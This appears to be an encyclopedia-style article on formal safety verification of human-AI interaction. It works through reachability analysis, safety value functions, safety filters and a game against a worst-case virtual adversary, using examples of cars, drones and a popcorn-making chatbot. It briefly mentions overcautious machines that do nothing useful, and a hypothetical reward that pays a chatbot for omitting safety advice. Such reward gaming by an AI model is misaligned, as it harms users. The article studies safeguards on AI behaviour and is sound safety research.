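# Formal safety verification of human-AI interaction with reachability and value functions

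## Why safety depends on the whole interaction

Formal safety verification of human-AI interaction is a set of methods for checking in advance whether an AI system can keep the people it interacts with out of harm, whatever they plausibly do next. The methods come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and robots. The central method is reachability analysis, which computes which situations can, or must, lead to a given set of bad ones. It usually uses a value function, which gives each situation a number for how close to failure things will get from there. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed extending these methods from vehicles and robots to AI systems in general, including chatbots, because the effects of an AI system's output depend on what people do in response.

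### A car approaching stopped traffic

Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of an automated car travelling fast towards a traffic jam. Accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but it could leave the car unable to stop in time, however hard it brakes afterwards. For illustration, suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the last stationary vehicle is 70 metres ahead with no room to steer round it. The car can slow by at most 8 m/s², the limit for emergency braking in *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of how driving models react to hazards in their path.

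The *state* of a system is the information that is enough to predict its future behavior, here the gap and the speed. An *action* is whatever the controller can choose at a given moment, here how hard to brake or accelerate. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action. The car follows basic mechanics, so stopping from a speed of $v$ under full braking takes $v^2/16$ metres, or 56.25 metres from 30 m/s. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here every state with a gap below zero.

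| Action during the next second | Gap afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Result of full braking from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 44 m | 30.25 m | Stops with 13.75 m to spare |
| Hold speed | 40 m | 56.25 m | Hits the queue at about 16 m/s |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39 m | 64 m | Hits the queue at 20 m/s |

After one second, the car has not hit anything in any of these cases, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would pass all three choices. But only braking leaves the car able to avoid a crash. The *safe set* consists of the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, which for this car means a gap of at least $v^2/16$. The remaining states form the *backward reachable tube*, where failure is unavoidable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the main computational method, uses "tube" for the states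 that lead to failure at any time within the period studied, and "set" for those that lead to it exactly at the end. Safety verification needs the tube because a crash at any time is a failure.

A computer can check whether a system can stay safe for ever by looking one step ahead. If every state in a set of safe states offers an action that keeps the next state in the set, the controller can keep choosing such actions indefinitely. Braking is such an action for the car, because the gap exceeds the stopping distance by 13.75 metres both before and after one second of braking.

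So a system can be unsafe even if it has not yet failed. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) illustrates this with a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In robotics, a state from which every possible future trajectory ends in a collision is called an "inevitable collision state", a term that *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) credits to Fraichard and Asama. These states are not rare in tests of driving systems. With a look-ahead of half a second, 22% of the samples in one of *ReactBench-AD*'s two datasets and 28% in the other were collisions that no constant braking up to the limit could prevent.

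The car example is simple because the traffic is stationary. When people can respond, the next state depends on their actions as well as the controller's. A state is then in the safe set only if the controller can avoid failure against every human behaviour the analysis allows.

### A child making popcorn

In Bajcsy and Fisac's conversational counterpart, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. The chatbot could have prevented this hazard by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

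The same terms apply to the chatbot's conversation with the child. The chatbot's action is its next message, and its policy is how it ordinarily produces one. The state includes which bowl the child has picked up, whether an adult is at home and what the child believes about metal in microwaves. The failure set contains the states in which the child has come to harm. Just as the car has a last chance to brake, the chatbot has a last chance to prevent harm. Once the child has the metal bowl in the microwave, a finger on the start button and no further questions, no later message can help.

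This problem is harder than driving because the chatbot can't see the kitchen, so most of the state is hidden from it, and because no law of mechanics predicts what a child will do with an instruction. Bajcsy and Fisac looked informally at whether a language model's general knowledge could partly make up for this. They wrote a longer dialogue in which a user whose parents are out asks how to make popcorn, and the assistant advises pouring kernels into a bowl, covering it with a plate and microwaving it for four minutes. They then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether the user might have come to harm. It replied that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, that steam could build up under the plate, and that four minutes might be too long. They rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from one invented dialogue. They also prompted the model to look for harm, and only after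 the conversation had ended, whereas a chatbot would have to recognize the danger while it could still change its advice.

### Values and needs

To decide which states belong in the failure set, Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish human values from human needs. Values correspond to what an AI system should optimise, such as a reward that accumulates over time or a measure of user preferences. Needs correspond to constraints that must always hold, because violating one does unacceptable and often irreparable damage. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". An interaction is safety-critical if a critical need could be violated during it, so that the AI system has to act to prevent the violation.

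A hypothetical scoring rule shows how penalising harm differs from constraining the system. Suppose a developer gives a recipe chatbot one extra point for every answer that leaves out the safety advice and is quicker to read, and subtracts 10,000 points for every burn. If the shorter answers cause one more burn in every 20,000 conversations, they still score higher, because they gain 20,000 points and lose only 10,000. A heavier penalty raises the number of shorter answers needed to outweigh a burn, but enough of them still can. A constraint instead rules out any action after which the user's need to avoid burns might go unmet, and the system optimises over the actions that remain.

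A system can often satisfy safety constraints by doing nothing. A robot that never moves never bumps into anybody, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return it. They also recall prototype automated cars that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Researchers therefore look for the largest possible safe set, since a small one is easy to find but makes the machine useless.

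The distinction also depends on how clearly the failure set is defined. A sensor can register a collision, but Bajcsy and Fisac list financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm alongside physical injury, and the boundaries of these harms are much less clear. Some needs also vary from person to person, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that a chatbot may fail to detect how a racist remark affects its reader, so they settle for a requirement that a system can act on, which is to avoid every state that it judges might be a failure.

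### The case against judging outputs one at a time

Most safeguards on language models inspect a message and pass or block it. The argument against relying on this alone is that harm lies in consequences, which depend on how people respond.

A shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living illustrates the premise about consequences. The example comes from *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-authored by Bajcsy and Fisac. The assistant fails if the balance falls below that level, which can happen without any single order looking alarming, and the text of an order does not show how much money is left.

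People's responses most clearly matter when an AI system only gives advice. In another of Pandya and colleagues' settings, an assistant gives a driver suggestions, and the car moves according to how the driver then uses the wheel and pedals. The popcorn case works the same way. "Take a bowl" is harmless if the kitchen holds only microwave-safe bowls, but dangerous if the nearest bowl is steel.

A safety check based only on the message must give the same verdict on that message in every state. If the message leads to harm in one state but not in another, the check will either miss the harm or block useful advice. More training examples do not help, because the message does not contain the information needed to distinguish the two states.

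Showing the checker the whole conversation helps, and GPT-4's comments on the popcorn dialogue suggest how. But such a checker is then predicting what will happen in a kitchen rather than classifying text, which is what the control theorists ask for. It also has to detect harm that builds up slowly. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes exchanges that are acceptable turn by turn but harmful as a whole. In one of its illustrations, a mental-health assistant is instructed to recommend professional help when signs of self-harm appear, but does so inconsistently because the signs accumulate over several turns.

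Blocking a message is also an action with consequences. Pandya and colleagues point out that an AI agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer a car heading for an obstacle at speed. In the kitchen, if the child has already put the metal bowl in the microwave and asks how long to run it, silence leaves the bowl there, so the safe reply is to tell the child to take it out.

Single-output checks are still useful. Step-by-step instructions for building a bomb are a standard target for them, and a rule against encouraging self-harm also catches what it should. The plausible readers of such messages include someone for whom they are dangerous, almost regardless of what came before, so the context adds little. A one-step check is also enough where mistakes are easy to undo. At 1.5 m/s, the car in the example stops within 15 centimetres, so a controller can simply brake when something comes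 close, without predicting what will happen later.

Hsu and colleagues prove that once the safe set is known, checking a single step is enough, even for a fast car. A safety filter, which vets each proposed action, only has to check whether the next state will still be in the safe set, because computing the set already accounts for later consequences. The argument therefore applies only to checks that ignore an action's later consequences, however many messages they cover. It does not establish how often today's output checks miss harm in practice, which is an empirical question.

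### From pursuit games to chatbots

The mathematics came from military research on missiles. In 1948 Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research body then working largely on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, discussions there of how a missile should chase an aircraft made no progress until the participants realised they also had to ask how the aircraft should best evade. Isaacs developed the differential game, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system through time. His first paper on the subject, in 1951, included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in an empty car park. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, records that the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book of 1965. Control engineers later used the same mathematics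 for safety. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, one aircraft must keep five miles from another that might make the worst possible manoeuvre, and engineers have also applied reachability to automatic landing and aerial refuelling. For cars, *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes computing and avoiding the inevitable collision states as an accepted definition of safety. Safety filters use such analyses to correct a machine while it runs. By Bajcsy and Fisac's account, these filters had served only physical systems, whose states are quantities like position and velocity, until their 2024 paper generalised the theory to AI systems such as chatbots.

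### What "verification" means here

Verifying a system in this tradition means showing that failure does not occur if certain assumptions hold. For example, if the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the queue stays where it is, a car that brakes fully from 30 m/s at a distance of 70 metres will not hit it. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop and crashes. The crash does not contradict the claim, because the claim assumed stronger braking. Hsu and colleagues stress that guarantees are conditional in response to the common complaint that formal methods promise "absolute safety". They tie every guarantee to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system must work, which can cover weather, terrain and the behaviour of other people.

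A verified claim must hold in every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to simulate. Testing with a thousand simulated drives shows only what happened in those thousand cases, and Bansal and colleagues give this as the reason most simulation-based approaches fall short.

For a conversation, the assumptions have to include some limit on what the person might do. A guarantee based on the child using the container the chatbot names does not cover a child who picks another. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that the AI system's learned components will limit the field to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Under a statistical assurance, a failure can happen with some small probability even when every assumption is right, which a strict if-then certificate would rule out.

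## The human and the AI as players in a game

Bajcsy and Fisac model the person and the AI system as two players in a *game* so that the mathematics can include assumptions about how people behave. In mathematics, a game is any situation where several decision-makers affect a common outcome. The players need not be rivals, and in most conversations with a chatbot they aren't.

### States, actions and update rules

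The game has three states, one each for the kitchen, the child and the chatbot in the popcorn example, because each changes in its own way. Both players act and also observe things outside the conversation.

| Part of the model | Symbol | In the popcorn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| World state | $s$ | What the bowl is made of, whether the microwave is running, whether an adult is at home |
| Human's internal state | $z^H$ | What the child believes about metal and intends to do next |
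| AI's latent state | $z^{AI}$ | The network's embedding of the conversation, a long list of numbers that summarises it |
| AI's action | $a^{AI}$ | The next message |
| Human's action | $a^H$ | A typed reply, a thumbs-down, or pressing start |
| Human's observation | $o^H$ | The sight of sparks |
| AI's observation | $o^{AI}$ | A web page the chatbot looks up, or a reading from a sensor |

Each state has an update rule, a function that gives its value in the next round. With $t$ counting the rounds, the rules are

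$$s_{t+1} = f^s(s_t, a^{AI}_t, a^H_t)$$

$$z^H_{t+1} = f^H(z^H_t, a^{AI}_t, a^H_t, o^H_t)$$

$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^H_t, o^{AI}_t)$$

Suppose the chatbot writes "Take a bowl", and the child takes a steel bowl from the cupboard and types "Done". The world state now includes a steel bowl on the counter. The child's internal state includes the belief that this bowl will do, since nobody has objected. The chatbot's latent state reflects that the user has a bowl, but not that it is steel.

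The AI's *task policy*, its ordinary way of choosing actions, is a function from its latent state $z^{AI}$ to its action $a^{AI}$. In a language model, an encoder turns the conversation into the latent state and a decoder turns that state into the next words. The child also has a policy, from $z^H$ to $a^H$, but the AI has no access to it.

The rule for $z^{AI}$ takes the human's whole action as an input. This suits a typed reply, but Bajcsy and Fisac also count an online purchase as a human action, and a chatbot learns of a purchase in another browser tab only if somebody mentions it. It is simpler to treat such actions as changes to the world that the AI may or may not observe later.

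### Possible worlds and possible minds

An analyst who could see $s$, $z^H$ and $z^{AI}$ together could check directly whether the child was heading for harm. Bajcsy and Fisac call this combination "privileged" because no player has access to all of it. The chatbot has no access to $s$ or $z^H$, or to the functions $f^s$ and $f^H$ that update them.

The AI's latent state $z^{AI}$ is stored in the computer's memory, and a neural network computes its updates. A program can therefore read it and use a *world model*, a learned version of $f^{AI}$, to predict how it will change. This is why the safety analysis runs entirely on $z^{AI}$.

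The latent state can stand in for the hidden states because it limits what they could be. Control theorists call such a summary an *information state*. In its simplest form, it is the set of all states that fit everything the decision-maker has done and seen so far. *11.2.2 Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, shows how to compute this set step by step. The computation starts with the possible initial states and keeps those that fit the first observation. After each action, it finds every state the action could lead to from the remaining states, then keeps those that fit the next observation.

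The popcorn conversation shows how the set grows and shrinks. Suppose an adult may or may not be at home, and the child may or may not know that metal sparks in a microwave. That makes four combinations of world and mind. The child writes that no adult is at home, which leaves two. The chatbot says "Take a bowl", and the child could pick up a steel or a glass one, so there are four again. If the chatbot asks what the bowl is made of and the child says glass, two remain, and metal is no longer a danger in either. If the chatbot doesn't ask, it has to plan for all four.

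Bajcsy and Fisac write $\hat{S}(z^{AI})$ for the set of possible worlds and $\hat{Z}^H(z^{AI})$ for the set of possible human internal states. They describe the latent state $z^{AI}$ as encoding these sets implicitly, which means that it does not list their members. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that two conversations with different dangers will get different embeddings, and if they get the same one, no analysis of $z^{AI}$ can tell them apart. Pandya and colleagues simplify further by decoding each latent state into a single estimate of the world. They acknowledge that one latent state can imply several real states, all of which would then have to lie outside the failure set.

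### The human action bound and the virtual adversary

The analysis also requires a *human action bound*, written $\hat{A}^H(z^{AI})$, which is the set of actions it assumes the person might take next when the AI is in latent state $z^{AI}$. Once an action is in the set, the analysis ignores how probable it is. At its widest, the bound contains everything a human could do. Designers can narrow it, for example by leaving out cases where people knowingly harm themselves. If the conversation shows that the child knows that microwaving metal is dangerous, such a bound would leave out microwaving the steel bowl. Deciding how wide the bound should be is difficult.

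*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) constructs such a bound for an automated car that meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Along one axis, the paper lets a pedestrian's velocity range from −2 to 2 m/s and a rider's from −8 to 0 m/s. The car keeps a probability for each type of person, and the bound includes a type's velocities only while its probability is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a car that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a pedestrian must allow for any velocity from −8 to 2 m/s. If that probability rises to 0.9, the car allows only for −2 to 2 m/s until the rider's probability returns to 0.2.

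The *virtual adversary* is an imagined human who always picks the most dangerous action within the bound. It exploits the AI's ignorance of what is in the person's mind and of what someone with that mind would do. In the kitchen example, the adversary can be a child who believes metal is safe and then presses start.

When the bound depends on what the AI currently believes, the adversary can also gain by keeping the AI unsure. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a simulated opponent that learned to move so that the car's belief stayed close to even between pedestrian and rider, which made the car slow to recognise which it faced. In Hu and colleagues' game, the car can in turn act to make the other person reveal their type when safety depends on it. The chatbot does something similar when it asks what the bowl is made of.

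### Why the game is zero-sum

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Bajcsy and Fisac's game is zero-sum because the AI tries to stay as far from failure as possible and the virtual adversary tries to bring failure as close as possible. The adversary's goal is clearly not that of a real child making popcorn.

The game includes an adversary because the guarantee has to hold whatever the person does. Let $m(a)$ measure how safely things turn out after human action $a$, with negative numbers meaning harm. Then $m(a) \geq 0$ for every action in the bound exactly when the smallest value of $m(a)$ is at least zero. The virtual adversary chooses the action that gives this smallest value, so checking safety against the adversary covers every allowed human. Bansal and colleagues explain the adversary in robust control the same way. A physical disturbance doesn't react to the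 controller, but whatever the controller chooses, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for it.

The adversary represents the AI's uncertainty. If the AI knew exactly what the child would do at each step, the bound would contain only that action, the adversary would have nothing to choose, and the game would become an ordinary planning problem. Pandya and colleagues' later model is close to this. It has no adversary and treats the person's response as part of how the world changes, averaging over what happens next, so the AI plans for the human responses it expects.

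Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, show why planning around a human's expected behavior can be dangerous. In their example, a drone flying near a worker turns left because it predicts that the worker will stop, and endangers both of them when the worker keeps walking. They model the interaction as a zero-sum game because a robot that is safe against the worst human response is also safe against the others.

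A common objection is that assuming a worst-case opponent makes a system overly cautious, because it guards against things people almost never do. This is a real drawback, and the usual remedy is to restrict the opponent's possible actions while keeping its aim the same. Christie and Losey, for example, let the designer limit the range of human actions that the robot considers.

Bajcsy and Fisac see two advantages in not weighting human actions by their likelihood. A set of predicted actions that treats common and rare behaviour alike protects even people who behave unlike the majority in the training data. They also expect such predictions to be harder to misuse for manipulation, since they don't show which response is most likely. The first advantage is more convincing, because the second applies only to the safety analysis. The task policy running alongside it may still predict people's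 likely responses quite well.

### Who moves first, and who knows what

In symbols, Bajcsy and Fisac's safe set is

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z^{AI}_0 : \exists\, \pi^{AI}\ \ \forall\, \hat{\pi}^H\ \ \forall\, \tau \geq 0,\ \ z^{AI}_\tau \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \,\}$$

Here $\pi^{AI}$ is an AI policy, $\hat{\pi}^H$ is a human policy that stays within the bound, $\tau$ is any later time, and $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$ is the failure set as the AI sees it. The symbols $\exists$ and $\forall$ mean "there is" and "for all". Their order matters because the same AI policy has to work against every such human policy.

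Suppose a robot and a person are about to meet in a corridor. Each must move to the north or south side, and they collide if they choose the same one. If the robot knew which side the person would choose, it could avoid a collision by taking the other. If it doesn't know, it needs an action that is safe whatever the person does, and neither side is. If the robot could also stop well short and wait, and the bound on the person's actions ruled out walking into a stationary robot, waiting would be safe whatever the person did.

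In Christie and Losey's game, the robot tries to minimize a cost. Game theorists call the cost when the human commits first and the robot can respond the *lower value*, and the cost when the robot commits first the *upper value*. If a collision has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, the corridor without the option of waiting has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. Christie and Losey conclude that a safety guarantee has to use the upper value.

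Their robot commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac's AI commits only to a policy, which can react to what happens. In each round the AI moves first and the adversary responds, but the AI can take account of the result before its next move. If the person in the corridor drifts north while still ten metres away, a robot following such a policy has time to go south.

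The virtual adversary is better informed than any real user, because its choices can depend on the AI's latent state and on the action the AI has just taken. Its choices still cannot depend on the AI's future actions. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) states this condition formally. If two sequences of controller actions are the same up to time $t$, the opponent's responses to them must also be the same up to time $t$. Theorists call such strategies *non-anticipative*. Without this condition, the adversary could choose a bowl to suit advice that the chatbot had not yet given.

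A real child chooses actions based on beliefs and intentions, without using embeddings. The guarantee still holds, because it covers any sequence of human actions within the bound, however the person chooses them. Chance is harder to handle because it affects what the AI observes. Hu and colleagues let the adversary choose the measurement noise as well. Bajcsy and Fisac's equation averages over the AI's observations, so it protects less against an unlucky one.

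### Assistance games and general-sum games

In an *assistance game*, the human and the AI have the same goal, but at first only the human knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ points to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

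Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. Without the robot, the human would make two paperclips, for 1.04 points, since one of each would give only 1.00. But a robot that takes this choice at face value will conclude that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1, and will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 points and shows the robot that the two are nearly equal in value. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

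The human in this game therefore has a reason to teach, unlike the virtual adversary, which has a reason to conceal. The order of play can differ too. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own, an advantage that would be unjustified in a safety analysis. Assistance games can also represent far more varied goals than paperclips and staples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$ possible human goals, whereas the few earlier studies had around ten or fewer.

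In a *general-sum game*, each player has a separate goal, and the goals may partly conflict. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) uses one to plan how an automated car drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The car comes up behind a slower human driver, and its objective rewards it for driving slightly faster than her and being ahead of her. The planner gives the car an incentive to pressure her into changing lanes. If she stays in her lane, the car changes lanes and overtakes her.

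The three games can lead to different following distances for the automated car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the automated car takes one second to react. If the driver in front brakes fully, the automated car behind covers 30 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs a gap of at least 30 metres.

Now suppose the automated car could close up to 15 metres to make the driver ahead move over. In the general-sum game, the car bases its choice on her likely responses. If getting past sooner is worth 1 point, a crash loses 5,000 points, and she brakes hard and causes a crash once in 10,000 times, the expected gain of 1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.5, so the car closes up. In the safety game, the bound on human actions includes hard braking, so the car must not close up, however rarely drivers brake like that. In an assistance game where she is the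 human, the car shares her payoff. If she would rather not have a car close behind her, it stays well back, even though the safety game would allow a gap of 40 metres.

Fisac and colleagues point out that a game-theoretic planner isn't necessarily aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective its designer chooses. A larger penalty for crashes would keep this car back as well. The car would still rely on a prediction of how she responds to pressure, and such predictions may not stay accurate. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports that when people repeatedly met an automated car that was trying to slow them down, the car's influence on them faded over time, both online and in person.

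The safety game itself gives no reason to overtake or to help anybody, so the AI still needs its task policy for that.

### True failure and inferred failure

The failure set also has two versions, because the harm happens in the world or in the person, while the analysis works on the latent state. The *true failure set*, $\mathcal{F}^*$, contains the combinations of world state and human internal state in which a critical need has been violated. It includes the internal state because two people in the same room can read the same message and only one of them be harmed by it. The *inferred failure set*, $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$, contains the latent states in which the AI infers that the person may have been harmed. Bajcsy and Fisac's safety condition is that $z^{AI}$ never enters the inferred set.

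The word "may" means that, if the AI's judgement were perfect, a latent state would be in the inferred set whenever at least one combination of world and mind consistent with it was in the true set. For example, if the microwave is running and the chatbot doesn't know whether the bowl is steel, the state counts as a failure even if the bowl is glass.

The less the AI knows about its user, the larger the inferred failure set therefore is. If it knew nothing, almost every state might already be a failure, and the safe set could be empty. Questions and observations are valuable because they rule out possibilities. Omitting a real failure from the inferred set is a more serious error than including a false one, because the AI can then satisfy its safety condition while someone is being harmed.

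### Four ways to specify failure

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish four ways to determine which states count as failures, according to whether a need is shared or personal and whether anyone has stated it to the AI.

*Factory rules* cover shared needs that people state explicitly. Society's representatives decide on them and designers build them in. Bajcsy and Fisac regard Constitutional AI as an early version. In this training method, a model learns to identify harmful responses by criteria its developer has chosen. People can read and debate factory rules before anyone uses the system, but whoever writes them has to foresee the situations they will apply to.

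*Common sense* covers shared needs that nobody bothers to state, such as not being electrocuted. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that developers can extract these needs from a model's general knowledge by prompting it. In addition to the popcorn dialogue, they asked ChatGPT whether two simpler situations were hazards. It correctly called a metal bowl in a microwave a hazard. Shown a picture of a bowl in an open microwave, it answered that this was generally not a hazard provided the bowl was microwave-safe. That answer is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the bowl is microwave-safe. When developers infer a failure set this way, they have to treat a situation that is safe only under some condition as possibly unsafe until somebody checks the condition.

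*Direct feedback* covers personal needs that the user states, such as a severe allergy. The user can tell the AI about a need, correct its answers or label them as harmful. This is probably the most reliable source for needs that people know about and are willing to mention, but a correction comes only after the AI has said something wrong.

Bajcsy and Fisac propose *need reading*, in which the AI infers a user's unstated personal needs from their behaviour. They imagine a future chatbot that detects signs that a topic distresses someone because of an undisclosed trauma. Need reading could prevent harm that the other methods would miss, but it is the most speculative of the four. The AI could infer wrongly and avoid a subject the person wants to discuss, and even a correct inference could feel intrusive.

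### Hard cases

Psychological harm is hard to handle because the AI may be unable to observe it. Suppose a chatbot makes a demeaning remark and the user replies "ok". The user may be hurt or may have hardly noticed. Under the "may" rule, the resulting state is in the inferred failure set either way, so the chatbot should not make the remark. This works for slurs, which a factory rule can list. It works less well for a subject such as bereavement, where almost anything would distress some plausible reader. If all such states counted as failures, the chatbot could not discuss the subject, even with people who need to. Somebody therefore has to decide, outside the mathematics, how much distress violates a critical need and how plausible the distressed reader has to be.

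Slow financial harm is easier to define, because money can be counted. Suppose the shopping assistant described earlier must keep its user's balance above £2,000, the user's monthly cost of living. If the balance is £2,600 and each order costs £90, six orders leave £2,060 and a seventh leaves £1,970, which is a failure. An assistant that tracks the balance can avoid this by stopping after the sixth order.

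But the user can spend money too. If the human action bound allows the user to spend another £500 before payday, only £100 of the margin is left for the assistant, and it has to stop after one order. The assistant can infer from common sense that the user needs to avoid financial ruin, but the £2,000 threshold is specific to the user and has to come from them or from bank records. If the assistant can't see the balance, it has to plan for the lowest one that fits what it knows.

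Conflicts between people's needs are harder still. Suppose an elderly man needs his falls to stay private, and his daughter needs to hear about every one. If both needs are constraints, the combined failure set contains every state that violates either. Once he has fallen and a home assistant knows about it, the assistant violates his need if it tells her and hers if it doesn't. Adding people can enlarge the combined failure set but never shrink it, and with enough conflicting needs no state is safe.

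Bajcsy and Fisac want a wide range of people to be able to specify their needs, but their four mechanisms include no way to settle conflicts between those needs. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a related problem, in which a robot acts for several people with different preferences. They note that impossibility theorems from voting theory can apply, and that people may act strategically, which makes their real preferences harder to learn. They also examine how much the loss from making a poor choice reduces the incentive to mislead. The temptation to mislead may be greater with needs, because someone who presents a preference as a need can veto what everybody else wants, while exaggerating a preference only shifts a total.

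## The safety value function

The definition of the safe set covers every AI policy, every human policy and all of future time, so checking it directly would mean simulating endless combinations. The *safety value function* avoids this by giving each state one number, the smallest safety margin from then on if the AI acts as safely as possible and the human takes the most harmful actions allowed. A state is in the safe set if this number is at least zero. An equation relating the values of states one round apart determines the number.

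### From margin to value

Let $z$ be the AI's latent state. The *safety margin* $\ell(z)$ is negative inside the failure set and otherwise measures how far the state is from failure. Designers usually choose a distance of some kind. In Pandya and colleagues' driving task, the margin is the smallest distance to any obstacle or to the edge of the road, and in their shopping task it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. Taking the smallest of several distances lets one margin cover several requirements, because it turns negative when any one of them is violated.

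Bajcsy and Fisac define the value of a starting state $z_0$ as

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\ \min_{\hat{\pi}^H}\ \min_{t \geq 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost minimum is the smallest margin reached during the interaction, once both players have a policy. The virtual adversary chooses the human policy that makes this margin as small as possible. The AI chooses the policy that makes the resulting margin as large as possible, given that the adversary will respond this way.

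For the car approaching stopped traffic, the margin is the gap to the queue, and $V$ is that gap minus the stopping distance. At the start, $V$ is 13.75 metres. After one more second at the same speed, the margin is still positive, at 40 metres, but $V$ has fallen to −16.25 metres. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute the same effect for a small simulated car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks further from the edges as the car goes faster.

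The safe set is the set of states with $V \geq 0$. If $V(z_0) \geq 0$, the policy that attains the maximum keeps every later margin at or above zero, whatever the person does within the human action bound, so the interaction never enters the failure set. Conversely, if some policy always avoids failure, whatever the person does within that bound, the smallest margin under that policy is never negative, so $V(z_0) \geq 0$.

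Whether failure is avoidable is a yes-or-no question, which game theorists call a "game of kind". Bansal and colleagues explain that reachability analysis turns it into a "game of degree", where the players compete over a quantity. Mathematicians already had equations for games of degree, and the sign of the result indicates whether failure is avoidable.

### Looking one round ahead

The margins from now on consist of the present one and all the later ones. The smallest of them is therefore the smaller of two numbers, $\ell(z)$ and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. If both players go on playing as well as they can, the second number is the value of the next state. This gives

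$$V(z) = \max_{a^{AI}}\ \min_{a^H \in \hat{A}^H(z)}\ \min\{\,\ell(z),\ V(z')\,\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows from $z$ after the two actions. Control theorists call this the *Isaacs equation*. It is the two-player version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. (Bajcsy and Fisac's version also averages $V(z')$ over what the AI might observe next.)

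The *action value* $Q$ is the same quantity after a particular action. With both players' actions fixed, it is the expression inside the outer maximum and minimum:

$$Q(z, a^{AI}, a^H) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\ V(z')\,\}$$

The AI judges each of its actions by the person's worst response, $Q(z, a^{AI}) = \min_{a^H} Q(z, a^{AI}, a^H)$. The value of a state is the largest $Q$ among the available actions. An action leaves the AI able to stay safe if and only if its $Q$ is at least zero. Robotics researchers use the same construction for physical disturbances. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, defines a $Q$ over the state, the control and the disturbance.

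The adversary moves second, as in Christie and Losey's upper value. The names "upper" and "lower" swap when the game uses margins instead of costs, so *MAGICS* (2024), which presents a method for training robot safety policies, calls this the lower value of the game.

The equation can have more than one solution. For example, if a car is parked 10 metres from a wall and stays there whatever anyone does, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes $V = \min\{10, V\}$. Every number up to 10 satisfies this, but the true value is 10. In general, $V$ is the largest solution, because any solution gives a margin that the AI can maintain, and $V$ is by definition the largest such margin. Algorithms that learn $V$ usually add a discount factor, which leaves only one solution.

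### A spending assistant worked through

The following example is constructed, with rules simple enough to solve by hand. An assistant advises a user who has funds $m$ and a number $c$ of recurring commitments, such as subscriptions or instalment plans, from 0 to 3. Each turn the user receives one unit of money and pays one unit for each commitment. If $c'$ is the new number of commitments, the funds become

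$$m' = m + 1 - c'$$

The assistant has two actions, "recommend" and "warn". After "recommend", the user either keeps $c$ the same or raises it by 1, up to the limit of 3. After "warn", the user lowers $c$ by 1 unless it is already 0. The user fails if $m$ drops below 0, so the margin is $m$.

$V$ is at most $m$, because the minimum includes the present margin. Suppose $c$ is at most 2 and the assistant warns every turn. Then the next $c'$ is at most 1, so the income covers the payments and the funds never fall. The present margin is therefore the smallest, so $V = m$.

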